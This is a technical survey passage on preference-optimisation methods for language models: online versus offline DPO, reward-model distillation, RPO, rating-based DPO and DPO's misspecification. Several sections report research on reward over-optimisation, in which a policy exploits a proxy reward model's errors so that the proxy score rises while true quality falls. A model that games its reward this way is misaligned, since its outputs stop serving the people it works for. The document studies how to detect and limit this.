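Online training with the new reward model beat offline DPO on all three tests. With UltraRM-13B, it did worse than offline DPO on two of them, so fresh samples don't guarantee a better policy. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of fresh samples, because the online and offline pairs differ in the source of both their responses and their labels.

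### Why fresh samples matter

Offline preference data record how people judge responses written by an earlier model, but the policy begins to write different responses as training changes it. Dong and colleagues cite a measurement from Anthropic's early RLHF work, in which the average ratio of the policy's probability to the reference policy's exceeded $e^{25}$, or about 72 billion. At that ratio, a response that the tuned policy writes once in a hundred tries would appear about once in seven trillion from the reference policy, too rarely for any dataset of reference samples to contain it.

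DPO's loss leaves the probability of responses missing from the preference data largely open. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) illustrate this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* with a prompt that has only three possible responses. The data contain two contradictory labels, one for A over B and one for B over A, and nothing about C. If the reference policy gives A and B equal probability, the loss is lowest whenever the tuned policy also gives them equal probability. A policy that gives each of them 50% reaches this minimum, but so does one that gives each of them 1% and C the other 98%, whether C is a good answer or gibberish.

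The same authors trained a small recurrent network on a toy version of the problem, a tree of choices with a single preference between two paths. DPO and two related methods moved a substantial share of probability to paths outside the preference pair, although the amounts varied widely between runs.

Fresh sampling limits this drift. If the policy starts to produce C, C will soon appear in the samples, and the reward model will score it. A low score makes C the rejected response in a new pair, and the next update lowers its probability.

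This works only if the reward model scores C correctly, and C may be just as far from the reward model's own training data. In Dong and colleagues' loop, the responses are new each round but the reward model never changes. They suggest that the reward model handles new responses better because judging a response generalises more easily than writing one. If the reward model doesn't generalise well enough, the loop will reward bad responses, and more rounds will produce more of them.

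### Optimising against a learned proxy

The main objection to a separate reward model is that its score is a proxy for quality, and a policy that optimises a proxy for long enough will exploit its mistakes. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) was the first paper to measure this problem carefully, using OpenAI's GPT-3 models.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" used a reward model in place of people, because human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements needed. The study treated the score of the 6-billion-parameter InstructGPT reward model, the "gold" model, as true quality. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and 90,000 of these were used to train smaller proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. The study then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, once by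 best-of-$n$ and once by PPO, and tracked the proxy and gold scores.

At first both scores rose. Later the proxy score continued to rise while the gold score peaked and fell. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, two formulas fit the gold score well:

$$G_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad G_{\text{PPO}}(d)=d\,(a-b\log d).$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the proxy and the method, and $b$ is unrelated to the KL coefficient $\beta$. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak for best-of-$n$ at $d=a/2b$, and the gain falls to zero at twice that distance. For PPO, the peak is at $d=e^{a/b-1}$, and the gain falls to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. Gao, Schulman and Hilton chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data with up to 1,000 samples per prompt, then found that it still held at up to 60,000.

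Larger proxies and more preference pairs gave higher gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 pairs, a proxy of any size was little better than chance. A policy five times larger gained less from optimisation but peaked at almost the same KL distance. A team with a separate reward model can choose $\beta$ after fitting the model, but in these experiments a KL penalty only had the same effect as stopping early and did not raise the gold score at any given KL distance. This result may be sensitive to other training settings.

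The formula for PPO also offers an argument for retraining the reward model on fresh human labels as the policy moves. Suppose a team covers the distance $d$ in $k$ equal stages, with a new reward model for each. If $a$ and $b$ stay the same and the distances add up, the total is

$$k\cdot\frac{d}{k}\Big(a-b\log\frac{d}{k}\Big)=d\,(a-b\log d)+b\,d\log k.$$

The last term, the benefit of retraining, grows with the distance but only with the logarithm of the number of stages. This result comes from a calculation rather than an experiment, and Gao, Schulman and Hilton expect it to fail when the stages become very short. It also doesn't apply to Dong and colleagues' loop, because that loop keeps one reward model throughout.

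The gold standard in this work was a model, so the measurements cover the gap between the proxy and its labels but not any gap between the labels and what people want.

### Over-optimisation without a reward model

The problem also occurs without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues tested DPO, IPO and SLiC, which apply different losses to the same implicit margin. IPO's squared loss penalizes deviation from a fixed margin, while SLiC's loss drops to zero once the margin is large enough. They trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on about 92,000 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts, using seven values of $\beta$ for each method and model size. GPT-4 then compared the models' summaries for 256 held-out prompts with those in the dataset.

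For all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the policy moved away from the reference. When a low $\beta$ let the policy move far, most of the 6.9-billion-parameter models performed best after a quarter of one pass over the data, then got worse. The smallest model began to decline almost immediately, while the largest was more robust and showed little or no decline with IPO. The PPO formula above also fitted these win rates, but a simple quadratic in $d$ fitted them about as well. DPO and SLiC showed a similar pattern on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model with Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data.

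The causes are probably different. In two-stage RLHF, the reward model scores new responses from the policy throughout training and may overrate some of them. DPO never scores a new response during training, but its loss has many minima, and the policies at some of them put probability on responses that nobody has judged.

Declining quality is also harder to detect during DPO training. For DPO and SLiC, the training loss and the implicit reward's accuracy on preference pairs had little relation to the win rate. A separate reward model's score is no better a guide once quality has peaked, since it can keep rising while quality falls. With either method, a team needs a measure of quality from outside the training loop to know when to stop.

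These two studies can't settle which route over-optimises sooner, because they used different models, tasks and measures of quality, and neither ran both routes on the same data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes the same inverted U for both routes. It also points out that the 2022 experiments gave no explicit law for the number of preference pairs, so a team cannot derive a safe distance directly from the size of its dataset.

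### Correcting one bias can strengthen another

A team that finds a fault in an explicit reward model can edit the model. Dong and colleagues subtracted 0.001 from a response's score for each character it contained. The length-controlled win rate then rose, but the Arena-Hard score fell (see the table above). They suspect that Arena-Hard favours long answers. They may be right, but *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to take such drops seriously. It argues that removing one bias from a reward often redirects the optimisation to other biases.

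One of their mathematical examples, with normally distributed features, shows how. Suppose a reward model gives $g_L$ points for each standard deviation of length and $g_C$ points for each standard deviation of expressed confidence, and neither feature makes an answer better. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the two in the reference policy's responses. At the optimum of the KL-penalised objective, average confidence lies

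$$\frac{g_C+\rho\,g_L}{\beta}$$

standard deviations above the reference policy's average. If the team deletes the length term, this becomes $g_C/\beta$, a change of $-\rho\,g_L/\beta$. Long answers often hedge, which makes $\rho$ negative, so the deletion raises confidence. With $\rho=-0.4$, $g_L=0.05$ and $\beta=0.1$, confidence goes up by 0.2 standard deviations, although the reward for confidence is exactly what it was. The reward for length had been holding it down.

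They looked for the effect in a real training run by tuning Llama 3.2 3B Instruct against an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model, using GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that compares several responses to the same prompt. Some runs had no length penalty, and others subtracted 4 or 8 points from the reward per 100 tokens. Between no penalty and the largest penalty, the average response shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. Stated confidence also predicted correctness less well. Multiple-choice accuracy did not change, and sycophancy did not change significantly.

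Training without the penalty did not change confidence or TriviaQA accuracy, so the penalty caused the damage. The shift towards confidence may not explain the whole loss of accuracy, because shorter answers also leave less room to work towards a fact. The experiment also covers only one policy and one reward model.

The theory also weakens the argument that a team can test a reward model before using it. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score from a fixed test set can always distinguish a successful correction from one that has moved the bias or lowered quality, even if the testers know the true reward. Their proof pairs one corrected reward model with four reference policies, and its effects differ across the four even though its test results don't. They also cite a 2024 comparison by Ivison and colleagues, in which the reward model with the highest RewardBench score produced the weakest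 PPO policy.

They show that it does work to compare the policies produced before and after the correction, measuring quality and the other suspect features in both. A team with a separate reward model can use best-of-$n$ sampling as a first check, without a full training run. None of the 30 published corrections they surveyed reported enough to rule out substitution.

Their framework also covers DPO-style methods, where the correction applies to the implicit reward. There is less evidence for these methods, because their training experiment used an explicit reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues had found that DPO with a length correction still over-optimised, and that it did worse than ordinary DPO over part of the range. Substitution would produce this result, but that study did not measure which other features had changed. DICE's length penalty is the same kind of correction,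 so anyone who uses it has reason to check the confidence and factual accuracy of the policy's responses as well as their length.

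## The case for training the policy to match a separate reward model

In Dong and colleagues' loop, the reward model scores every response, but DPO receives only the ranking. Its loss therefore treats a pair scored 5.0 and −5.0 the same as a pair scored 2.3 and 2.2. To keep the size of the gap, some researchers use a loss much like DPO's to train the policy's implicit margin to match the explicit margin, which is the difference between the reward model's two scores. They keep a reward model they can inspect and improve, and still avoid reinforcement learning.

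### Matching margins instead of labels

Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, borrow the term distillation from the practice of training one network to reproduce another's outputs. Write $\Delta r=r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)$ for the explicit margin between two responses and $g_\theta=\ell_{\pi_\theta}(x,y_1)-\ell_{\pi_\theta}(x,y_2)$ for the log-ratio gap. The loss is the squared difference between the two margins:

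$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{distill}}(r,\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_1,y_2)}\Big[\big(\Delta r-\beta\,g_\theta\big)^2\Big].$$

The team first trains a reward model on its preference pairs, then uses it to score all the responses once, before policy training begins. The pairs need no labels at this stage, because swapping the two responses flips the sign of both margins and leaves the loss unchanged. The team can therefore add as many unlabelled pairs as it likes. REBEL applies the same squared loss to fresh samples.

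Fisch and colleagues prove that if the pairs cover every possible response and the reward is finite, the policy that minimises this loss is $\pi^*$, the optimum of two-stage RLHF. $\pi^*$ makes the loss zero on every pair, and any other policy with zero loss must have the same log-ratio gaps as $\pi^*$. Because probabilities sum to 1, those gaps determine the policy, so it must be $\pi^*$. The proof does not require the reward to come from a Bradley-Terry model.

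The main advantage of distillation is that it gives the policy a finite target, which DPO lacks when each pair has a single label. The distillation loss is lowest when the log-ratio gap $g_\theta$ equals $\Delta r/\beta$, where $\Delta r$ is the reward model's margin, and it rises if the policy overshoots. Suppose one annotator preferred A to B, and a reward model trained on many similar pairs scores A 1.39 higher. At $\beta=0.1$, distillation stops widening the gap at 13.9, while DPO would keep widening it.

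The reward model also learned from single labels, so its margins could grow without bound too. They stay moderate only if the team regularises the reward model or stops its training early enough. A badly overfit reward model with margins of 50 would give the policy a finite but useless target.

A finite target also doesn't determine how much probability goes to responses outside the training pairs. In the earlier example with three possible responses, a policy that gives A and B 1% each and C 98% has zero distillation loss if A and B have equal rewards. The theorem rules this out by assuming that some pairs include C, but real datasets leave out almost every possible response.

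### Allowing for doubt about the reward model

A single reward model may be wrong, so Fisch and colleagues also propose a pessimistic version that uses a family of $k$ plausible reward models, $r_1,\dots,r_k$. It looks for the policy that does best under whichever member of the family rates it lowest:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{i}\;\Big(\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r_i(x,y)]-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r_i(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\Big).$$

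The second term subtracts the average score of the reference policy's responses, because each reward model has its own arbitrary zero. A small family of reward models may not contain a good one, but a very large family will contain some model that penalises almost any given change to the policy, so the policy will hardly move.

For training, they turn this into a loss:

$$\min_{i}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{distill}}(r_i,\theta)+\gamma\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta).$$

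The policy is trained to match whichever reward model it is already closest to, and that model can change with every small batch of examples. The KL penalty runs in the opposite direction from the usual one, so it is large when the policy stops giving responses that the reference policy often gives. This discourages the policy from moving all its probability to C. The penalty is useful even with one reward model, where it amounts to considering every reward with nearly the same margins and favouring those whose optimal policy stays near the reference.

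The loss approximates the worst-case objective less closely than the paper's theorem suggests. The proof swaps the maximum and the minimum, which in general requires the family of reward models to include all weighted averages of its members. If two reward models give exactly opposite scores, for example, the best worst-case policy is the reference policy, because any gain under one model is a loss under the other. But the distillation term is zero when the policy matches either model. With only a few reward models, the method therefore lets the policy match any one of them and pulls it towards the reference policy, but doesn't guarantee worst-case performance.

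### Tests with biased preference data

Fisch and colleagues tested the method on data with a known fault. They trained an "oracle" reward model on human preferences between summaries of Reddit posts, relabelled all the pairs with it, and treated its scores as the truth. The oracle scored the longer summary higher in 61% of pairs where the lengths clearly differed. They drew seven training sets of 30,000 pairs, in which the longer summary won between 20% and 80% of the time. The further this share fell below 61%, the more misleading the policy's training data was about length.

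For each set, they trained one reward model for plain distillation and five for an ensemble. They trained each ensemble member on a different subset of the pairs, in which the longer summary was preferred 20%, 40%, 50%, 60% or 80% of the time. All the policies and reward models started from PaLM 2 XS, a small Google model.

When the longer summary won half the time or less, every distillation method beat both DPO and IPO on the oracle's score (p < 0.01), and the ensemble generally did best. When the longer summary won more than 60% of the time, distillation from one reward model did best and again beat DPO and IPO (p < 0.01). DPO with only the reversed KL penalty added did no better than the distillation methods, which suggests that much of their improvement comes from matching the margins.

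The single reward model was trained on the same skewed pairs as DPO, which gave it no better information about length. Its advantage more likely comes from smoother, finite targets. The test also somewhat favours explicit reward models because the oracle is one, and training a reward model to imitate another may be easier than training it to imitate a person.

The gains were small on Anthropic's helpfulness data, which had no added bias. With Gemini 1.0 Ultra as judge, the ensemble method beat the supervised model in 65.8% of comparisons, plain distillation in 65.6% and DPO in 64.2%. In direct comparisons, the ensemble method beat DPO by 49.7% to 46.9%, while plain distillation and DPO tied at 48.2% each.

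### Reward-aware Preference Optimization and Nemotron-4

NVIDIA used the same idea on a much larger model. The *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (Adler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes Reward-aware Preference Optimization (RPO), which the team developed after having two problems with DPO. The probabilities of both chosen and rejected responses fell during training, and gains on one benchmark usually came with losses on others. The team blamed this partly on pairs in which the rejected response was almost as good as the chosen one, because DPO pushes their probabilities apart however small the difference in quality.

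RPO compares the margins as probabilities. Let $a=\beta g_\theta$ be the implicit margin and $b=\eta\,\Delta r$ the explicit margin multiplied by a scale $\eta$. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RPO}}=\sigma(b)\log\frac{\sigma(b)}{\sigma(a)}+\big(1-\sigma(b)\big)\log\frac{1-\sigma(b)}{1-\sigma(a)},$$

the KL divergence between two predictions of which response wins. It is zero when $a=b$. For a pair with an explicit margin of 1.39 and $\eta=1$, the policy's implicit reward should predict that the better response wins 80% of the time. DPO would aim for 100%.

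The scale $\eta$ sets how strongly a difference in the reward model's scores favors one response over the other. Doubling $\eta$ raises that 80% to 94%, and as $\eta$ grows without limit, the loss becomes DPO's. A team also needs $\eta$ to rescale the reward model's scores when they are not log odds. At the optimum, the log-ratio gap is $\eta\,\Delta r/\beta$. The Nemotron team fixed $\eta$ at 1 and tried values of $\beta$ from 0.001 to 1.

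Training began with DPO, followed by three rounds of RPO. Each round started from the previous checkpoint and used it as the reference policy. Both stages also included a small supervised loss on the chosen responses.

| Benchmark | Supervised model | After DPO | RPO round 1 | RPO round 2 | RPO round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench (conversation, out of 10) | 7.99 | 7.90 | 8.21 | 8.31 | 8.22 |
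| GSM8K (school mathematics, %) | 87.9 | 88.5 | 91.1 | 91.8 | 92.3 |
| HumanEval (coding, %) | 66.5 | 67.1 | 70.7 | 68.3 | 73.2 |
| IFEval (instruction following, % of prompts) | 61.4 | 61.7 | 78.2 | 79.9 | 79.9 |

These results come from successive training stages of one model, so they don't compare RPO with DPO. RPO started from the DPO checkpoint and used 300,000 pairs, selected with a looser quality filter, while DPO had used 160,000. A second stage of DPO on the larger dataset might have produced some of the same gains.

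Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), also at NVIDIA, provide the missing comparison in *Reward-aware Preference Optimization*. They treated the Nemotron-4 reward model as the true judge and trained Llama 3 models to score highly with it. For each of 120,000 prompts, they sampled several responses and labelled the highest-scoring one as chosen and a random one as rejected. DPO used only these labels, while offline RPO also used the judge's exact score margins. The table gives each method's win rate in per cent against the supervised model on AlpacaEval prompts, as scored by the judge. With two responses per prompt, the squared distance gives the same loss as Fisch and colleagues' distillation, up to a constant factor.

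| Training | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, offline | 71.6 | 82.2 |
| RPO with KL distance, offline | 72.8 | 80.9 |
| RPO with squared distance, offline | 62.8 | 73.7 |
| RPO with KL distance, online, true judge | 77.9 | 85.5 |
| RPO with KL distance, online, learned reward model | 58.5 | 52.2 |

Offline RPO did about as well as DPO, even with perfect margins. This counts against the view that the size of the margin is valuable in itself. But this comparison had no wrong labels, and the case for a finite target is strongest when some labels are wrong.

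The squared distance did clearly worse, which is hard to reconcile with its good results on summaries. It may have done worse because it is very sensitive to pairs with large margins, where the KL loss is nearly flat. Training settings probably matter too, since a later group had to cut the learning rate tenfold to get good results from distillation.

For Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Instruct, NVIDIA replaced the offline recipe with REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), as Sun and colleagues note. This reinforcement-learning method compares each sampled response's score with the average of the others for the same prompt. Sun and colleagues also show that RLOO is equivalent to RPO with the squared distance, fresh samples and $\eta=1$. In that sense, training still matched implicit rewards to explicit ones, but on the model's own new responses.

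### Using ratings in place of a learned reward model

Some preference datasets already contain a score for each response, such as the GPT-4 scores in UltraFeedback. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (Viano, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses the difference between two such scores, the rating gap $\Delta\hat r$, so a team does not have to train a reward model.

The gap between two responses' ratings can carry much more information than a label saying which is better. If the true margin is 5, the better response wins 99.3% of comparisons, and if it is 6, it wins 99.8%. Telling these two margins apart takes many hundreds of labels but only one pair of accurate ratings. This is why the known error bounds for learning from labels alone grow exponentially with the range of rewards, while Viano and colleagues' bound with accurate ratings does not.

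Their first method, RDPO, assumes that the policy should maximise a hidden reward plus a weighted rating. Repeating the DPO derivation with this sum gives

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RDPO}}=-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\,g_\theta-\frac{\beta}{\beta_1}\Delta\hat r\Big),$$

where a smaller $\beta_1$ means more trust in the ratings. The rating gap becomes a handicap that the implicit margin has to overcome. With $\beta=\beta_1$ and a rating gap of 2, an implicit margin of 2 gives the same loss as a margin of zero does in DPO. The loss still falls forever as the margin grows, so RDPO has no finite target on its own. The theory limits the margin by restricting the set of policies, and adding a penalty with the same purpose improved results for two of the models.

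The second method, ML-RDPO, treats each rating gap as the true margin plus normally distributed noise with variance $V$. This adds a distillation term to the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ML-RDPO}}=-\log\sigma(\beta\,g_\theta)+\frac{(\Delta\hat r-\beta\,g_\theta)^2}{2V}.$$

A team can drop the second term for any pair without ratings. In one experiment with Mistral 7B, ML-RDPO still did better than DPO when only half the pairs had ratings.

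Viano and colleagues trained three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on UltraFeedback and measured their win rates against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as judge. Across the six combinations of model and benchmark, RDPO came first in three and second or third in the others. ML-RDPO came first in two and RPO in one. Viano and colleagues attribute RPO's uneven results to a loss that is not smooth and is hard to tune, but the RPO loss given in the Nemotron report is as smooth as DPO's.

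The comparison between ML-RDPO and plain distillation is less informative than it looks, because the two methods have almost the same target. The experiments set $V$ to 0.01, and setting the derivative of the loss to zero shows that the best implicit margin then exceeds the rating gap by less than 0.01. Any difference in results must therefore come from how training proceeds, and the learning rate was ten times lower for distillation.

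They also corrupted the ratings by swapping the two scores in 10% or 30% of pairs. RDPO with $\beta_1=1/40$ soon got worse, while RDPO with $\beta_1=1/10$ hardly changed. Adding random noise to the ratings had a similar effect. Their theorem guarantees that for ratings of any quality, some value of $\beta_1$ gives an error bound no worse than DPO's. Finding that value exactly requires knowing how wrong the ratings are. They tried five values on one model and reused the best for the other two.

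Neither kind of corruption resembles a systematic bias. If GPT-4 overrates long answers, it does so throughout the dataset. The labels may not provide an independent check, because UltraFeedback's labels are synthetic too. In that case, ML-RDPO's assumption that the label and the rating for a given pair err independently would be false.

### Building a target over several candidates

The methods so far mostly work on pairs. Zhang, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *DDO-RM*, start with any number of candidate responses to a prompt. Their method gives each candidate a policy score, the average log-probability of its tokens, and converts the scores into probabilities $p_i$ that sum to 1 over the candidates. It then reweights these with the reward model's scores $r_i$:

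$$q_i=\frac{p_i\,e^{\lambda r_i}}{\sum_j p_j\,e^{\lambda r_j}},$$

where $\lambda$ sets the size of the step. Training moves $p$ towards $q$ by minimising the cross-entropy $-\sum_i q_i\log p_i$. Suppose three candidates start out equally likely and have rewards of 2, 1 and 0. With $\lambda=1$, their target probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%.

This is the formula for $\pi^*$ applied to a short list, with the current policy in place of the reference policy. Because the algorithm recalculates $q$ from the current policy at each step, the target moves once the policy reaches it. In the example, the next target would be 87%, 12% and 2%. Further steps push the best candidate towards certainty, and no term in the loss holds the policy near a fixed reference. Distillation and RPO do not have this problem as long as their reference policy stays fixed.

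The evidence is thin so far. Zhang and colleagues trained Pythia 410M, a very small model, on UltraFeedback with only two candidates per prompt. Over three seeds, the DDO-RM policy scored the chosen response higher in an average of 56.0% of test pairs, against 52.4% for DPO. Both are close to the 50% expected by chance. The measure also favours DDO-RM, which trains the average log-probability directly, while DPO trains a total log-probability relative to the reference policy. No judge compared the models' generated text.

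Zhang and colleagues call the results preliminary and say the fair comparison would be with PPO using the same reward model. It is also unclear how much extra responses per prompt would help. Sun and colleagues extended RPO to four responses per prompt and found no significant improvement over two.

### Whether the policy inherits the reward model's errors

A policy that perfectly matches the reward model also copies its mistakes, and a small $\beta$ magnifies them, just as it magnifies errors in the labels. Supporters reply that DPO fits every label as if it were certain, including the wrong ones, while a reward model trained on thousands of labels can average out random mistakes. Copying the reward model may therefore do less harm than copying the labels, although averaging doesn't remove mistakes that most annotators share.

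Offline matching also gives the policy less opportunity to exploit the reward model, because the reward model scores only a fixed set of responses. In online training, Sun and colleagues saw the usual over-optimisation when they replaced the true judge with a reward model trained on its labels. The learned model's scores kept rising while the judge's fell, and the final policies did much worse than offline DPO. They did not try offline matching with the learned model, so the best test of it remains the experiment with biased summaries. In that experiment, the errors the policy copied from the reward model did less damage than DPO's own errors.

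An ensemble helps further if its members make different mistakes. Suppose five reward models each misjudge 30% of pairs. A majority vote is wrong on 16% of pairs if their errors are independent, but still on 30% if they all misjudge the same pairs. Taking the lowest score doesn't help in the second case either, because every model scores the same responses too high.

In experiments by Fisch and colleagues, an ensemble of reward models with different length biases helped. When the training data favoured short summaries, the policy mostly matched the members that had learned to favour long ones. An ensemble made of checkpoints from a single reward model's training run did not help. They also cite a 2023 study by Eisenstein and colleagues, which found that ensembles reduce but do not eliminate the exploitation of reward models.

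The successful ensemble depended on knowing which bias to vary. It also needed counterexamples, and even in the most skewed dataset a fifth of the pairs had the minority preference. If the longer summary had won every time, no subset could have given a reward model an example of a shorter one winning. Members that share a base model and a set of labels may also share many other errors, in which case their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. To find such errors, a team needs judgments from a source that the ensemble wasn't trained on.

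## Whether the two routes lead to the same policy

Distillation and RPO move a policy towards the optimum of two-stage RLHF by matching a reward model's margins. DPO aims for the same optimum without a separate reward model. According to its derivation, it reaches that optimum only under ideal conditions, and several papers since 2025 have worked out what happens when those conditions fail.

### When the routes agree

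Suppose annotators choose between responses according to the Bradley-Terry model with some true reward $r^*$, and let $\pi^*$ be the best policy for that reward under the KL penalty. Two-stage RLHF and DPO both reach $\pi^*$ if optimisation is exact, the reward model can represent $r^*$, the policy can represent $\pi^*$, and there are unlimited labels on pairs that link every response to every other. RLHF fits a reward model and then optimises the policy against it. DPO trains the policy directly, so that the difference in implicit reward between any two responses to a prompt matches the true difference.

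The two routes can still differ during training. In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) prove that DPO on fresh samples follows nearly the same gradient as two-stage RLHF if it samples its pairs in a particular way, but the approximation gets worse as rewards grow. When they raised the reward scale from 0.4 to 4 in a small experiment, two-stage RLHF gained a clear advantage over DPO.

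Flexibility is the hardest condition to meet. A model with 8 billion weights cannot represent most distributions over the responses to a single prompt, because there are far more possible responses than weights. Statisticians call a class of models misspecified when no model in it can represent the true distribution.

### DPO as a projection

Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, work out what DPO finds when the policy class is too small. Let $P_r$ be the probability, under reward $r$, that $y_1$ beats $y_2$, and let $n(x,y_1,y_2)$ be the number of times the dataset compares that pair. With unlimited labels, the implicit reward that DPO learns is the one that minimises

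$$\sum_{x,y_1,y_2} n(x,y_1,y_2)\;\mathrm{KL}\big(P_{r^*}\,\|\,P_{r}\big)$$

among all the implicit rewards that the policy network can express. This follows directly from the DPO loss, because the average loss on a pair is this KL divergence plus a constant.

DPO can be described as projecting the true reward onto the set of rewards that the network can express. The true reward is a point in a space with one axis for every response, and the expressible rewards form a surface of much lower dimension. DPO picks the point on that surface closest to the true reward, using a measure of distance that depends on the counts $n$ of how often the dataset compares each pair of responses. If the true reward lies on the surface, DPO finds it whatever the counts are. Otherwise, DPO has to accept errors on some pairs to reduce them on others, and it gives more weight to the pairs compared most often.

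Two-stage RLHF chooses from the same limited policy class as DPO. If its reward model has learned $r^*$, it picks the policy with the highest expected reward after the KL penalty. Unlike DPO, it is then guaranteed to pick a policy whose expected reward is at least as high as the reference policy's, because the reference policy is also in the class and has no KL penalty.

### An example with three responses

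In a simple example, one prompt has three responses, $a$, $b$ and $c$, with true rewards 3, 1 and 0. The reference policy gives each a probability of one third, and $\beta=1$. The policy has a single weight $\theta$ and gives each response a probability proportional to $e^{\theta f}$, where $f$ is 1 for $a$, 2 for $b$ and 0 for $c$. The unrestricted optimum $\pi^*$ gives $a$ a probability of 84%. No value of $\theta$ comes close to this probability, because the probability of $a$ always lies between those of $b$ and $c$.

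The implicit reward here is $\theta f$ plus a constant, so the implicit margin between $a$ and $c$ is $\theta$. The true margin is 3. If nearly all the pairs compare $a$ with $c$, DPO therefore ends with $\theta$ near 3. The three responses then have weights $e^3\approx20.1$, $e^6\approx403.4$ and 1, which add up to 424.5, and the expected reward is

$$\frac{3\times20.1+1\times403.4+0\times1}{424.5}\approx1.09.$$

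The reference policy's expected reward is $4/3 \approx 1.33$, so training has made the policy worse. DPO correctly learned that people prefer $a$ to $c$. But this policy can only raise $a$ above $c$ by raising $b$ twice as far, so $b$ now has 95% of the probability, and the best response, $a$, has dropped from 33% to 5%.

Now optimise the true reward over the same class. The derivative of the KL-penalised objective is zero when

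$$\theta=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_\theta}(f,r^*)}{\beta\,\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_\theta}(f)},$$

which gives $\theta\approx0.27$ and an expected reward of 1.40. The table adds what DPO would do with other mixtures of pairs.

| Training | $\theta$ | $a$ (%) | $b$ (%) | $c$ (%) | Expected reward | After KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference policy) | 0 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
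| DPO, mostly $a$ against $c$ | 3.00 | 4.7 | 95.0 | 0.2 | 1.09 | 0.20 |
| DPO, mostly $a$ against $b$ | −2.00 | 11.7 | 1.6 | 86.7 | 0.37 | −0.29 |
| DPO, mostly $b$ against $c$ | 0.50 | 30.7 | 50.6 | 18.6 | 1.43 | 1.35 |
| DPO, all pairs equally often | 0.37 | 31.9 | 46.1 | 22.1 | 1.42 | 1.37 |
| True reward, same policy class | 0.27 | 32.5 | 42.7 | 24.8 | 1.40 | 1.38 |

When the dataset compares each pair of responses about equally often, DPO does almost as well as the policy class allows. It does worse when one pair dominates the dataset, and the direction of its error depends on which pair that is.

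Two-stage RLHF reaches 1.40 only if the reward model has learned the reward of $b$. With unlimited labels, a flexible reward model can learn this even from rare comparisons, because it can fit every pair at once. With few labels, its score for $b$ depends on how it generalises. If it generalised along the same feature $f$, it would score the responses 3, 6 and 0, and two-stage RLHF would also end at $\theta=3$ with an expected reward of 1.09.

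Gopalan and colleagues use a similar example to prove that what they call preference reversal can occur. Their three responses have rewards of 1, 2 and 0, and $f$ values of 1, −1 and 0. When most pairs compare the first response with the third, DPO raises the probability of the first and so lowers that of the second, which is the best. The policy then ranks the two best responses in the wrong order, and its expected reward falls below the reference policy's, though only slightly at $\beta=10$, from 1 to 0.97. If most pairs had compared the first response with the second, DPO would have raised the probability of the second instead.

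Their proof assumes a large $\beta$, which keeps the policy close to the reference, but the example works at any $\beta$ because its implicit margins are exactly proportional to $\theta$. Some familiar explanations for DPO's failures don't apply to the example, because the labels are clean and unlimited, the optimisation is exact, and the reference policy gives every response a good chance of appearing. Each example has only one weight, so neither shows how large the effect is in a real network with billions of weights.

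### AuxDPO, the proposed fix

Gopalan and colleagues' remedy relies on many different rewards leading two-stage RLHF to the same policy near the reference policy. In the three-response example, a small increase in $\theta$ raises the probability of $b$, lowers that of $c$ by the same amount and leaves that of $a$ unchanged, so the reward of $a$ does not affect the best small step.

Their method, AuxDPO, gives each response in the dataset an extra adjustable score, $\delta$, and adds $\delta(x,y_c)-\delta(x,y_r)$ to the implicit margin in the DPO loss. It restricts these scores to changes in reward that would not alter the best small step:

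$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\delta(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]=0,$$

where the gradient is taken at the reference policy's weights. The extra scores can then absorb the part of the true reward that the policy can't express.

In the example, the restriction lets $\delta$ take any value for $a$ but requires the same value for $b$ and $c$. Training can set $\delta$ to 2.5 for $a$ and zero for the others, with $\theta=0.5$. This gives exactly the right margins: 3 between $a$ and $c$, 2 between $a$ and $b$, and 1 between $b$ and $c$. Because every pair fits, the result no longer depends on how often each pair appears in the dataset, as long as they all appear.

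The result is 0.5 instead of 0.27 because the theory holds only for large $\beta$. At $\beta=10$, AuxDPO would reach 0.050, close to the true optimum of 0.046. Rafailov and colleagues' default of $\beta=0.1$ is far too small for the theory to hold unless the rewards are very small.

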